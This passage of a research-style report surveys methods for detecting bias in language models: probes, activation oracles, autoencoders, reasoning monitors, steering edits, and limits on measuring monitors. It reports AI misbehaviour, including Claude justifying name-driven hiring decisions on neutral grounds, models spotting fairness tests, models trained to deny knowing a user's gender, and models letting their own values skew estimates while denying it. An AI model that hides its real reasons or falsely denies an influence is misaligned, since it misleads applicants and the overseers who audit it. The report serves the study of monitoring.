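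A probe can get closer to measuring whether a model used information in its prompt if the probe's labels better reflect that use. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave two open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. If a model answers B without the hint and D when the hint points to D, the hint caused the answer D. In a control prompt, the same hint points to B, and the model answers B as it did without the hint. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the answer it suggests, so telling them apart requires the run without the hint.

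Denamganaï trained a linear probe on labels from these extra runs. The probe's AUROC on two sets of questions was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The probe could often have identified the hints that changed an answer just by whether they pointed to a wrong option, because those hints always did, while the control hints usually pointed to right ones. On one of the question sets, this shortcut alone reached an AUROC of 0.82. When the comparison covered only questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, the shortcut stopped working, but the probe still reached 0.84, with a wide confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.96.

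This is encouraging for bias monitoring, because an applicant's name can influence a model's answer the way a hint does. However, the hints moved Qwen's answers by 15 to 35 percentage points, while names moved GPT-3.5-turbo's interview rate by about two points. A weaker influence may leave a weaker signal in the activations and gives researchers fewer positive examples to train on.

### Classifiers for biased activations

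Other detectors use bias itself as the label. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) took most of its training data from BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "can't be determined". Li and colleagues labelled a response biased if the model chose the stereotyped answer and unbiased if it chose the correct one. They added 10,266 examples from MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects such as physics, and labelled every response to them unbiased.

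The detector is a linear probe that reads only the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Its score is the estimated probability that the response is unbiased. If the score is below 0.5, the system treats the response as biased and adds a correcting vector to the activation. Across six open-weight models, accuracy on held-out examples peaked above 90 percent in the middle layers.

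The detector is useful for choosing which responses to correct. Llama 2 13B answered 49 percent of BBQ questions correctly without correction, 53 percent when the system corrected every response, and 74 percent when it corrected only those the detector flagged.

The detector is less accurate on kinds of bias that were not in its training data. Li and colleagues trained separate classifiers for 11 categories, such as age, religion and disability. Each classifier was 85 to 94 percent accurate on its own category, but usually below 80 percent on the others. The one trained on gender questions was right on 77 percent of the race questions. A classifier trained on all 11 categories did well on each, but every test question came from BBQ. Linear classifiers are also sensitive to simple cues in the test format, so the researchers removed the fourth option from the MMLU questions to match the three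 in BBQ questions.

A high accuracy therefore means that the detector can tell when a model is about to give a stereotyped answer to this kind of question. That is one response to one question, and a detector trained on such labels inherits the same unit. BBQ's own bias score is a statistic over many answers. For questions whose text doesn't settle the answer, the score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × ( 2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a person − 1 )

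Suppose two models each answer 100 of these questions, where the correct answer is always "can't be determined". One model answers 60 correctly, names the stereotyped person 20 times and names the other person 20 times. Its errors are evenly split, so its bias score is 0. The other model answers 80 correctly and names the stereotyped person in all 20 of its errors, which gives a score of 0.2. A perfect detector of stereotyped answers would flag 20 responses from each model. BBQ's scores differ because they also count the errors that name the other person.

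The same problem would be worse in hiring. A rejection contains no stereotyped option for the model to choose, so FairSteer's labels do not define a biased rejection. The classifier would still score every résumé, but nobody has shown what the scores would mean.

### Similarity between concepts

*BiasLens*, a method from *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025), uses no labelled answers. It compares how closely a model associates a target concept, such as "doctor", with two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female".

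For each concept, GPT-4o writes 150 sentences about it. At every layer, a linear classifier learns to separate the activations on these sentences from those on random text, and its weights give a direction for the concept. The method then takes one neutral prompt, such as "This is a description of the person", and pushes the model's activations along the concept's direction until the classifiers are 99.9 percent confident that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, translates the final activations before and after the push. The normalised difference between the two lists is the concept's vector C. The bias score is

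S = | cos(C_target, C_ref1) − cos(C_target, C_ref2) |

where cos is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If "doctor" had a similarity of 0.60 with "male" and 0.48 with "female", its score would be 0.12. The score would also be 0.12 if the two similarities were the other way round, because the formula drops the sign.

Gao, Wan and colleagues report "strong agreement" between BiasLens and older measures of bias, with a rank correlation above 0.85. They compared BiasLens with four measures based on model outputs in each of three models. The 12 correlations ranged from −0.94 to 1.00, and only four were above 0.85. Each correlation covers just six concepts, such as food and service in reviews, so a value of 0.94 means that the two rankings match except for two adjacent concepts swapped. The reference concepts in these comparisons were positive and negative sentiment,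 not groups of people. Two further comparisons concerned gender and occupations, and their correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.79.

BiasLens returns one score for each model and set of concepts without using any applicant's résumé, so even a perfect correlation would not make it a monitor of responses. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score for "surgery" was 0.113 between public and private insurance and 0.030 between white and black. These scores could help an auditor decide which biases to test first, but they don't measure how many patients would receive different advice. They would also be the same for every response the model gave, so a monitor that used them to rank responses would do no better than chance.

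### Systems that describe activations in words

Some newer tools return text instead of a score. An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. The training tasks included answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

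One test in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) involved a protected attribute, gender. It used models that other researchers had trained to tailor answers to users of one gender and to deny knowing that gender when asked. The oracle had to identify the gender from activations on prompts that did not reveal it, and the paper describes the oracle as almost always correct. So an oracle, like a probe, can detect that a model represents someone's gender. The test did not measure whether gender had changed a particular answer.

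Oracles are less reliable on harder questions. Karvonen and colleagues warn that theirs often guesses wrong and will answer even when its confidence is low. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on naming a secret word from activations, and accuracy ranged from 17 to 65 percent depending on the oracle and the method. Asking an oracle to write down its confidence gave no useful signal. The Gemma 2 9B oracle gave "100" almost every time, although only 22 percent of its answers were correct.

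Calculating the probability that the oracle gives to each of the 20 possible words worked much better, raising accuracy to between 53 and 65 percent. The resulting confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.92. An auditor could do the same with the question "Did the name change this decision?", which has only two possible answers. But the auditor could learn little from the secret-word results about how accurate the oracle would be on that question, and would have to rerun the decisions with other names to find out.

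A natural language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the pair to minimise the average of

‖ h − R(z) ‖²

where h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation. The descriptions they obtained mention traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from the conversation. They also contain many false claims about the text. General themes are right more often than specific details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

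Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to detect when Claude recognised that it was being tested. The rate of descriptions indicating this moved in the expected direction when the researchers made the tests more realistic or edited the activations. But they found no evidence that the rate is calibrated, and recommend using it only to compare conditions. This suggests that a bias auditor could compare how often race comes up in descriptions of two models' activations, but should not treat that rate as the share of decisions that race influenced.

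A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description either. Suppose the describing model always wrote "male" for "female" and "female" for "male", and the rebuilding model reversed the swap. The reconstruction would be just as good, but a human reader would get every applicant's gender wrong. Denamganaï proved that this holds for any consistent swap of meanings.

In the hint experiment, the descriptions contained much less information about the hint than the activations did. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint, even though a simple probe could often detect whether it had caused the answer. Monitors that read the descriptions closed at most 8 percent of the gap between their baseline and a perfect score. An activation oracle, which Denamganaï tested only on Gemma, did no better. It was given one general request that didn't ask about the hint,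 so a more specific question might have revealed more. Still, if a description doesn't mention an applicant's race, that is weak evidence that race didn't affect the model's answer.

### Monitors that read the written reasoning

Reading what the model writes before it answers takes fewer resources than training an oracle. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how closely bias in this reasoning correlates with bias in the answer in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* Five open-weight models answered BBQ questions and explained their thinking, and a larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each explanation was biased. Across 11 types of bias, the correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 in every model. It was often moderate, between about 0.30 and 0.56, for age, nationality and socioeconomic status.

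Suppose that 30 percent of answers and 30 percent of their explanations are biased, and that the correlation between bias in an answer and bias in its explanation is 0.5. A monitor that flagged every biased explanation and no others would catch 65 percent of the biased answers, and 35 percent of its flags would be on unbiased answers.

The true link may be stronger than these correlations suggest. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including answers that went against the stereotype and answers of "can't be determined" when the text gave the answer. Llama's judgements of the reasoning may also contain errors. The reasoning did affect the answers. Giving models unbiased reasoning they had written themselves generally improved their answers, while biased reasoning made the answers worse.

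Reviewers can read and quote written reasoning, so they don't need a probe when a model writes that an applicant is too old to learn new software. But a model can also leave the reason out, as Claude did in Karvonen and Marks's test. Activations may reveal the influence of an unstated reason, though only to a detector trained on suitable labels.

### The detectors on the three screeners

The table shows what each detector would report on the three invented screeners if it measured its own label perfectly. Screener One favours group A by name, Screener Two considers only employment records, and Screener Three favours group A for office jobs and group B for warehouse jobs. The fifth row shows a probe like the one in the hint experiment, with names in place of hints.

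| Detector | Meaning of its output | Screener One | Screener Two | Screener Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for group membership | The activations encode group A | 1,000 flags | 1,000 flags | 1,000 flags |
| FairSteer's classifier | The model is about to give a stereotyped answer | No flags | No flags | No flags |
| BiasLens | The model links a concept more closely with one group | One score for the model | One score for the model | One score for each type of job |
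| Oracle or autoencoder | A statement about the activations | Probably names the group | Probably names the group | Probably names the group |
| Probe trained on reruns | Another name would change the decision | Some flags | No flags | Some flags |
| Monitor of written reasoning | The text expresses bias | No text to read | No text to read | No text to read |

The probe for group membership flags every applicant from group A, because all three screeners receive the names and may encode them. Reporting these flags as biased decisions would be a mistake, especially for Screener Two, which ignores the name. An auditor can still use the flags to estimate each applicant's group, while allowing that the probe may make more mistakes with one group than the other.

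BiasLens might not distinguish Screener One from Screener Two. Screener Two could get a high score because a model may associate "good employee" more closely with group A even if names don't affect how it screens résumés. For Screener Three, an auditor could compute separate scores for "office worker" and "warehouse worker". Both might be high, but the formula drops the sign, so the scores would not show that the two preferences are opposite.

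Only the probe trained on reruns separates Screener Two from the others. A real probe of this kind would make mistakes, and even a perfect one would miss Screener Two's ten-point gap.

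## Testing whether group membership changes the decision

Reruns can supply the labels for training a probe, but an auditor can also use them alone to test for bias. The auditor changes the applicant's name, or edits the activations that represent it, then runs the model again and compares the decisions.

### Matched pairs

The simplest test compares the model's decisions on a matched pair, such as one résumé under two names. If the answer is yes or no, the auditor doesn't need to sample it repeatedly. Before choosing a token, the model computes a raw score for every candidate, called a logit. With z₁ for the logit of "yes" and z₀ for the logit of "no", the probability of "yes" among the two allowed answers is

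p = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₀)

The total effect of the name on the decision about application x is then

TE(x) = p(x with name A) − p(x with name B)

For the earlier résumé, where the probabilities of "yes" were 0.60 and 0.52, two runs are enough to calculate the total effect of 0.08. An auditor who saw only sampled answers would need about 4,900 runs of each version to estimate that effect with a standard error of one percentage point. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of "yes" depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the auditor has to average over many samples.

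The average of TE(x) over many applications is the name's effect on the interview rate. For Screener Three, this average is zero if the two groups send equally strong applications, because the effects of 0.10 for office jobs and −0.10 for warehouse jobs cancel out.

What the auditor swaps also matters. Keita and colleagues ran an extra test on 300 résumés in which the male and female versions had the same descriptive wording and differed only in name, honorific and pronouns. Three of four models gave the male version a higher salary estimate when the prompt cast the model as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when the prompt cast it as a senior expert. Names also suggest education, income and citizenship, so a name swap doesn't isolate race.

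Recent models mostly pass the basic test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Shortlisting rates for Black-coded and White-coded names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

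However, some versions of the test give no information. When the models ranked one profile shown under four names, they tied all four every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually called it a fairness test. They also tied profiles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which both the names and the quality of the profiles varied. The models rarely described these as fairness tests.

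### Editing the activations

An auditor can also leave the text alone and edit the activations. Activation steering adds a multiple of the difference between two groups' average activations. To push an activation h from group A towards group B with strength α, the auditor replaces it with

h′ = h + α(μ_B − μ_A)

Affine editing moves the activation to the midpoint between the groups instead. With u for the direction of the difference, scaled to length 1, the formulas are

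b = (u·μ_A + u·μ_B) / 2

h′ = h − (u·h − b)u

In the earlier example, μ_A was (5, 5), μ_B was (2, 1), u was (0.6, 0.8) and a new résumé had the activation (5, 4). Steering with a strength of 1 adds (−3, −4) to that activation, which gives (2, 0). A strength of 40 gives (−115, −156), which is far from either group's average.

For the affine edit, the group averages lie at 7 and 2 along u, so b is 4.5. The new résumé lies at 6.2, which is 1.7 too far towards group A. Subtracting 1.7 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.98, 2.64), which lies at 4.5. The edit moves every applicant to the same position along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

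These edits can test whether a model uses the group information that a probe finds in it. The probe gave identical results on both models, but the affine edit changes this applicant's interview score in only one of them. The score falls from 6.2 to 4.5 in the model with interview weights (0.6, 0.8) and stays at 1.6 in the model with weights (0.8, −0.6).

### Hiring prompts with realistic details

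Karvonen and Marks used affine editing on models whose decisions already showed bias. They took 111 résumés for IT jobs, varied the names and pronouns on each to signal different races and genders, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

With simple prompts, four open-weight models had racial gaps of less than about two percentage points. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The largest gap in the study was 12 points, and whenever a bias emerged it favoured Black or female candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description did not remove the bias.

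The gaps also depended on the format of the answer. With Meta's description in the prompt, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered directly, but no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the strongest candidates.

In their written reasoning, the models justified these decisions on neutral-sounding grounds. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet assessed the same military IT career under two names. It recommended interviewing Tamika Williams because her skills were transferable, and rejected Todd Baker partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

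Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and gender using short synthetic scenarios rather than résumés. When they applied the affine edit at every token and layer, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting. The edit also worked on anonymised résumés that mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. This suggests that the directions captured something more general than names.

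The bias shrank after the edit, which is good evidence that the edited directions carried it in those prompts. They may also have carried other information. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B's score on the MMLU exam questions fell by 3.7 points, and its interview rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. The other models lost about one point or less on MMLU. An edit that made a model accept everyone would also close the gap, so an auditor should report the overall interview rate too.

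### Mortgage decisions

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used steering on models whose decisions looked fair. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. The model approved 27.13 percent of the applications with Black names and 27.27 percent of those with White names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. It approved only the application with the White name in 12 of these and only the one with the Black name in 10. If the model favoured neither group, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 83 percent of the time.

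The activations still differed between the two versions. At the last token of the prompt, the length of the average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. But the activations themselves also grew, and the difference was only about 1 percent of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46.

Tripathy and Buckmann then steered the model on a sample of 100 pairs. The model had approved 32 of the applications with White names. Adding 40 times the average difference in the middle layers, in the direction of the Black names, turned nearly all of those approvals into denials. Steering was much less effective on denied applications with White names and on applications with Black names, whether approved or denied.

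In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best on applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, it produced no reliable flips, because at the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave the two permitted answers less than half of the total probability.

Late layers of Gemma were insensitive to steering, so Tripathy and Buckmann inserted the layer 46 difference at layer 24. This flipped all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They take this as evidence that the model amplifies information relevant to its decision and then suppresses that information's influence. But the layer 46 difference is longer than the layer 24 difference, so the same strength makes a larger edit.

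### Courts, credit, admissions and medicine

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tied the size of their edits to the range of gender or race signals that a model shows on ordinary text. They removed the signal already present in an activation and then added a chosen amount:

h′ = h − ρu + λv

Here ρ is the activation's distance from a neutral point along u, and v is u rescaled so that λ from −1 to 1 covers the model's range. They ran each input at 11 values of λ, fitted a straight line to the outputs and used its slope to measure sensitivity.

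The four tasks were judging a defendant from a transcript of their speech, rating a loan applicant, admitting a student and answering medical exam questions about a patient. Most models showed little bias on the admissions and medical tasks with either input tests or steering, so steering doesn't find bias on every task.

On the credit task, steering often revealed more bias than stating the applicant's gender did. The table shows percentage points, and a negative number means the model was less likely to rate women a bad credit risk.

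| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

A test using names supports the steering result. Cyberey and colleagues removed the stated gender and inserted names that US parents give almost only to girls or almost only to boys. The gaps moved towards the steering estimates, and Fin-Llama3's gap changed direction to match. But the result depends heavily on the choice of names, because Llama's gap was only 1.26 points when the test used all names that are at least 90 percent female or male. The steering figures are also on a different scale from the gaps. They are slopes per unit of λ, so the two ends of the range differ by about twice the number shown.

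The courtroom results are harder to interpret. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often than speakers of mainstream English. Steering it towards the Black end of the race direction gave a sensitivity of 19.7 points, compared with 4.6 for a race direction built from different texts. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often. The three general-purpose models also convicted less often when the prompt said the defendant was Black and more often when steered towards the Black end of the race direction, so an auditor would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

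### Whether sensitivity to an edit is a bias risk

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that a model can pass an output test and still hold information about race that could change its decisions in other circumstances. Karvonen and Marks's hiring results make this concern plausible, since the same models looked fair with simple prompts and biased with realistic ones.

A sceptic can reply that this edit changes the activations by 40 times as much as an average name swap, which is more than any actual swap does. Decisions that flip under such a large edit may therefore be weak evidence of how the model decides in ordinary use.

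A very small effect of race could produce both of the mortgage results, with almost no decisions flipping in matched pairs and nearly all flipping under steering. Suppose the logit for approval exceeds the logit for denial by 1.5, and changing the name reduces this margin by 0.05. The model still approves the mortgage. If the effect grows in proportion to the edit, a steering edit 40 times as large reduces the margin by 2.0, and the model denies the application. Changing the name alone would flip only approvals with a margin below 0.05.

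There would be more reason to treat latent sensitivity as a risk if steering predicted biases that later appeared with ordinary inputs. Cyberey and colleagues' name test is some evidence that it can. Karvonen and Marks also explored whether a model's internals could predict how biased it would become on realistic prompts. They found a suggestive correlation, but in only a few models, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

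Steering can also be misleading about which group a model favours. Pushing Gemma-3 12B towards Black names led it to deny mortgages, but the same model favoured Black candidates in the realistic hiring prompts. The tasks are different, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who had used the mortgage result to predict the hiring bias would have got its direction wrong. A decision that flips under a large edit is a good reason to test more kinds of prompt, but it doesn't measure how many applicants the model treats unfairly.

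### Placebo and isolation checks

Several checks can make a steering result more informative. The first is to measure the size of the edit. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) divides the length of the edit by the average length of the activations at that layer. In the mortgage study, the average difference was about 1 percent of the activations' size, so an edit of 40 times that difference is about 40 percent. If that edit is at right angles to the original activation, the cosine similarity between the activation before and after is about 0.93, whereas changing the name in the text leaves it close to 1.

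Smaller edits can stay within normal variation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the edited activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, which is within the range of 0.90 to 1.11 that covers the central 90 percent of natural variation between inputs.

A placebo edit tests whether the direction matters or whether any push of that size would change the decision. Random directions can have substantial effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction moved the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. The learned direction moved it by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, which still supported an effect specific to the learned direction.

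Raj compared the real directions, for behaviours such as flattery and refusal, with three placebos: a random direction of equal length, a direction learned after shuffling the labels, and a direction matched for how much it disrupted answers to unrelated prompts. The real directions had larger effects than all three. An auditor of mortgage decisions could make a shuffled-label placebo by shuffling which name in each pair counts as Black, recomputing the average difference and scaling it to the original length.

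Tripathy and Buckmann used pairs of names from the same racial group as their placebo. The resulting vectors flipped far fewer approvals, but they were also much shorter, and the study does not describe scaling them up. The weaker effect could therefore come partly from the smaller edit.

Their decisions also came from the letters "A" for approve and "B" for deny, so steering could favour a letter rather than a decision. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering directions for multiple-choice answers, then reassigned the letters and applied the same directions. On questions about social norms, steering moved the models more towards the original letter than towards the original meaning in all five reassignments. On another dataset, the meaning had the larger effect.

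Those directions came from examples with different correct answers, so they could easily encode the answer letters. The mortgage direction is less likely to do so because it came from pairs in which the model nearly always gave the same answer. But a large edit could still favour "B" whatever it stands for. To check, an auditor can make "A" mean deny and "B" mean approve, then repeat the same edit.

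An isolation check asks whether the edit disturbed other information. Cyberey and colleagues used the Sobol' index, which is the share of the variation in the output y that one input variable xᵢ explains by itself:

Sᵢ = Var( E[y | xᵢ] ) / Var(y)

In Llama 3.1 8B, credit history had an index of 0.33 before any change, 0.34 after steering for gender and 0.37 after adding names. Across the most important variables in four models, steering changed the index by at most 0.01, and names changed it by up to 0.07. This suggests that steering did not disrupt how the models used the financial details. But the check would not detect an edit that also made every applicant seem more reliable by the same amount, because adding a constant to every output doesn't change the index.

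Even an edit that passes these checks may work through a process the model doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common edits, including those based on average differences, often push activations outside their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute, but others activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

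In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting such pathways in four language models. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance from an edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour was worse than chance at identifying edits that succeeded through a planted pathway. A better test kept later neurons within their ranges from ordinary runs, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. It worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but was often unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

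Hidden pathways may be rare in some models. In GPT-2 and Pythia without planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 30 percent did in one grammar test, where the researchers had deliberately kept the edit away from the directions the model normally uses. Liu and Chen's edits based on average differences went up to five times the natural difference, so these results are only limited reassurance about an edit of 40 times that difference.

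### Gaps that run through permitted features

Screener Two passes the matched-pair test even though it has a ten-point gap at the first employer. The gap arises through employment records, so changing the name has a total effect of zero for all 2,000 applicants. Steering along a direction that represents only the name changes no decisions, and moving every applicant to the midpoint of that direction does not change the gap.

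Good matched-pair studies exclude this kind of gap by design. Vohra and Ravikiran showed every profile under names from every group, so no group had weaker applications. This is the right way to isolate the effect of a name, but it removes the difference between applicant pools that causes Screener Two's gap. An employer therefore can't use their results to predict the gap among its own applicants.

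An auditor who built the direction from the employer's real applicants might make the opposite mistake and conclude that Screener Two uses the name when it doesn't. As in the earlier example, that direction would mix the name with the employment record, so steering along it could change the screener's decisions. Building the direction from matched pairs avoids this error, but the auditor then has to measure the gap separately, using the employer's actual decisions.

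## Whether a single biased response can be identified

Matched pairs and edited activations can show that a name changes a model's decisions, and by how much on average. A monitor that flags biased responses has the harder task of picking out the individual responses that the name changed. When a model samples its answers, an auditor often can't identify those responses even after unlimited runs, so there may be no correct labels to check the monitor's flags against.

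### A bias that appears only in the distribution

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem outside hiring. Value leakage is their term for a model's own preferences, such as for morally good outcomes, influencing an answer against the user's wishes. In one test, they asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet with a friend under which they will donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeds a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. Another version swaps the causes. Both versions ask for the most accurate estimate.

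The threshold is the median of the model's answers to the same question without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side about half the time. With q for the share of estimates that land on the good side, averaged over the two versions, the measure is

bias = 2 × (q − 0.5)

Averaging matters because a number in the prompt can pull estimates towards it, whichever side is the good one.

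Betley and colleagues collected 100 answers per model for each version of nine questions. The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means about 90 percent of their estimates were on the good side. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the frontier models, 0.16, with 58 percent of its estimates on the good side.

Betley and colleagues write that they cannot determine whether any particular response was biased, because they measure bias by comparing distributions. Some individual responses do look suspicious. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 would trigger the good donation by estimating fewer than 40 million spots. In the summary of its reasoning, the estimate falls from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, with repeated assurances that it is honest. But an unbiased model might also lower its estimate several times, since nobody is sure how many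 spots a giraffe has.

They can still estimate how many responses were biased. They assume that a share m of the responses is biased and always lands on the good side, while the rest behave as if there were no bet. With q₀ for the good-side rate without the bet,

q = m + (1 − m) × q₀

m = (q − q₀) / (1 − q₀)

For q = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.5, m is 0.8. Out of 100 responses, 80 are biased, and 10 of the other 20 land on the good side by chance.

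The total effect of the bet is smaller, at 40 responses in 100, because half of the 80 biased responses would have fallen on the good side anyway. The two numbers would be equal if the bias acted only on estimates that would otherwise have fallen on the bad side. Betley and colleagues consider that implausible, since the bias would have to select exactly those responses, but their own data give it some support. Models tended to reason for longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side, as we would expect if they mostly revised the estimates that led to the bad cause. The true number of biased responses could therefore lie between 40 and 80.

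Because of this uncertainty, an auditor may be able to show that some denials of bias are false without knowing which ones. Suppose 30 of the 90 good-side responses state that the bet had no influence. If 80 of the 90 are biased, only 10 are not, so at least 20 of the 30 denials are false. Betley and colleagues use this kind of count to put a lower limit on the number of false denials. If only 40 are biased, all 30 denials could be true, because they could all be among the 50 unbiased responses.

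### Influence without a changed decision

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example of the same gap. A model guesses at random on a four-option question. When the prompt contains a hint, the model follows it 80 percent of the time and guesses otherwise. It therefore picks the hinted option in 25 percent of runs without the hint and 85 percent with it.

The model follows the hint in 80 of 100 runs. In 20 of those 80, it would have guessed the hinted option anyway, so the hint changed the answer in only 60. Guan and colleagues count all 80 as caused by the hint, while Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, use the same numbers and count only the 60.

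In hiring, the stricter count includes only attributable responses, those in which the decision would have been different without the signal of the protected attribute, such as a name. Fu and colleagues use the term "causal recall" for the share of these responses that a monitor flags. It excludes cases where the name influenced the model's reasoning but not the decision.

Suppose a model writes some reasoning before deciding on a job application. Over many runs on the same application, it rejects 60 percent of the time when the name is typical of group A and 70 percent of the time when the name is typical of group B. The total effect of the name is ten percentage points, so in 100 runs with the B name, at least 10 of the 70 rejections must be attributable to the name.

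The B name could cause more than 10 rejections, because it may also prevent some. A different name early in the reasoning might lead the model to focus on an applicant's strengths in one run and on a gap in employment in another. At the extreme, the B name would cause 40 rejections and prevent 30, which still leaves a difference of 10. These rates therefore only narrow the chance that the name caused any given rejection to between one in seven and four in seven.

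### Bounds on causal recall

Let p₁ be the rejection rate with the B name and p₀ the rate with the A name. The smallest possible share of attributable rejections among all rejections with the B name is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here R is 0.10 / 0.70, or 1/7. Now let T be the share of these rejections that a monitor flags. If π is the true attributable share, r the causal recall and s the share of the other rejections that the monitor flags, then

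T = π × r + (1 − π) × s

An auditor can measure T, but not π, r or s. Since s lies between 0 and 1, r must lie between 1 − (1 − T)/π and T/π. This range is widest when π takes its smallest possible value, R, which gives

max( 0, (T + R − 1) / R ) ≤ r ≤ min( 1, T / R )

Fu and colleagues proved that these bounds hold whenever p₁ is greater than p₀ and only the name differs between the two sets of runs, even if the name sometimes prevents a rejection. Melody Guan, Yuxiang Xie and Bowen Baker published equivalent bounds in an October 2026 research note, *Beyond g-mean²*.

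Suppose exactly 10 of the 70 rejections are attributable. If the monitor flags 20 percent of the rejections, its 14 flags could include all 10 or none, so causal recall could be anything from 0 to 1. If it flags 90 percent, it leaves 7 unflagged. In the worst case all 7 are attributable, and causal recall is 0.3.

The bounds are much tighter when the name has a larger effect.

| Rejected with A name | Rejected with B name | R | Causal recall if T = 0.2 | Causal recall if T = 0.9 |
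|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 0.14 | 0 to 1 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.86 | 0.07 to 0.23 | 0.88 to 1 |
| 0% | 70% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

More runs would give better estimates of p₀, p₁ and T but would not close the gap between the bounds, because Fu and colleagues constructed a case for every value in between that fits all the observed rates exactly. Narrowing the range requires an extra assumption about how the model or the monitor works.

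For effects as small as those in many hiring studies, the bounds usually don't narrow the range of possible recall. If a name raises the rejection rate from 50 to 52 percent, R is about 0.04, and a monitor that flags between 4 and 96 percent of the rejections could have any recall from 0 to 1.

The derivation uses only the monitor's flags, so it applies whether the monitor reads activations, reads written reasoning or guesses. The bounds don't prove that any of these monitors fails. A monitor that flagged all 10 attributable rejections and 4 others would be very useful, but an evaluation based on these rates alone could not distinguish it from one that missed all 10.

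### Scores that use only the upper bound

Guan and colleagues had already proposed the upper bound as a measure of sensitivity. Their reasoning was that a useful monitor should flag at least as many responses as the intervention must have caused. They multiply this by a measure of how rarely the monitor raises false alarms:

score = min( 1, T / R ) × √( N₁ × N₀ )

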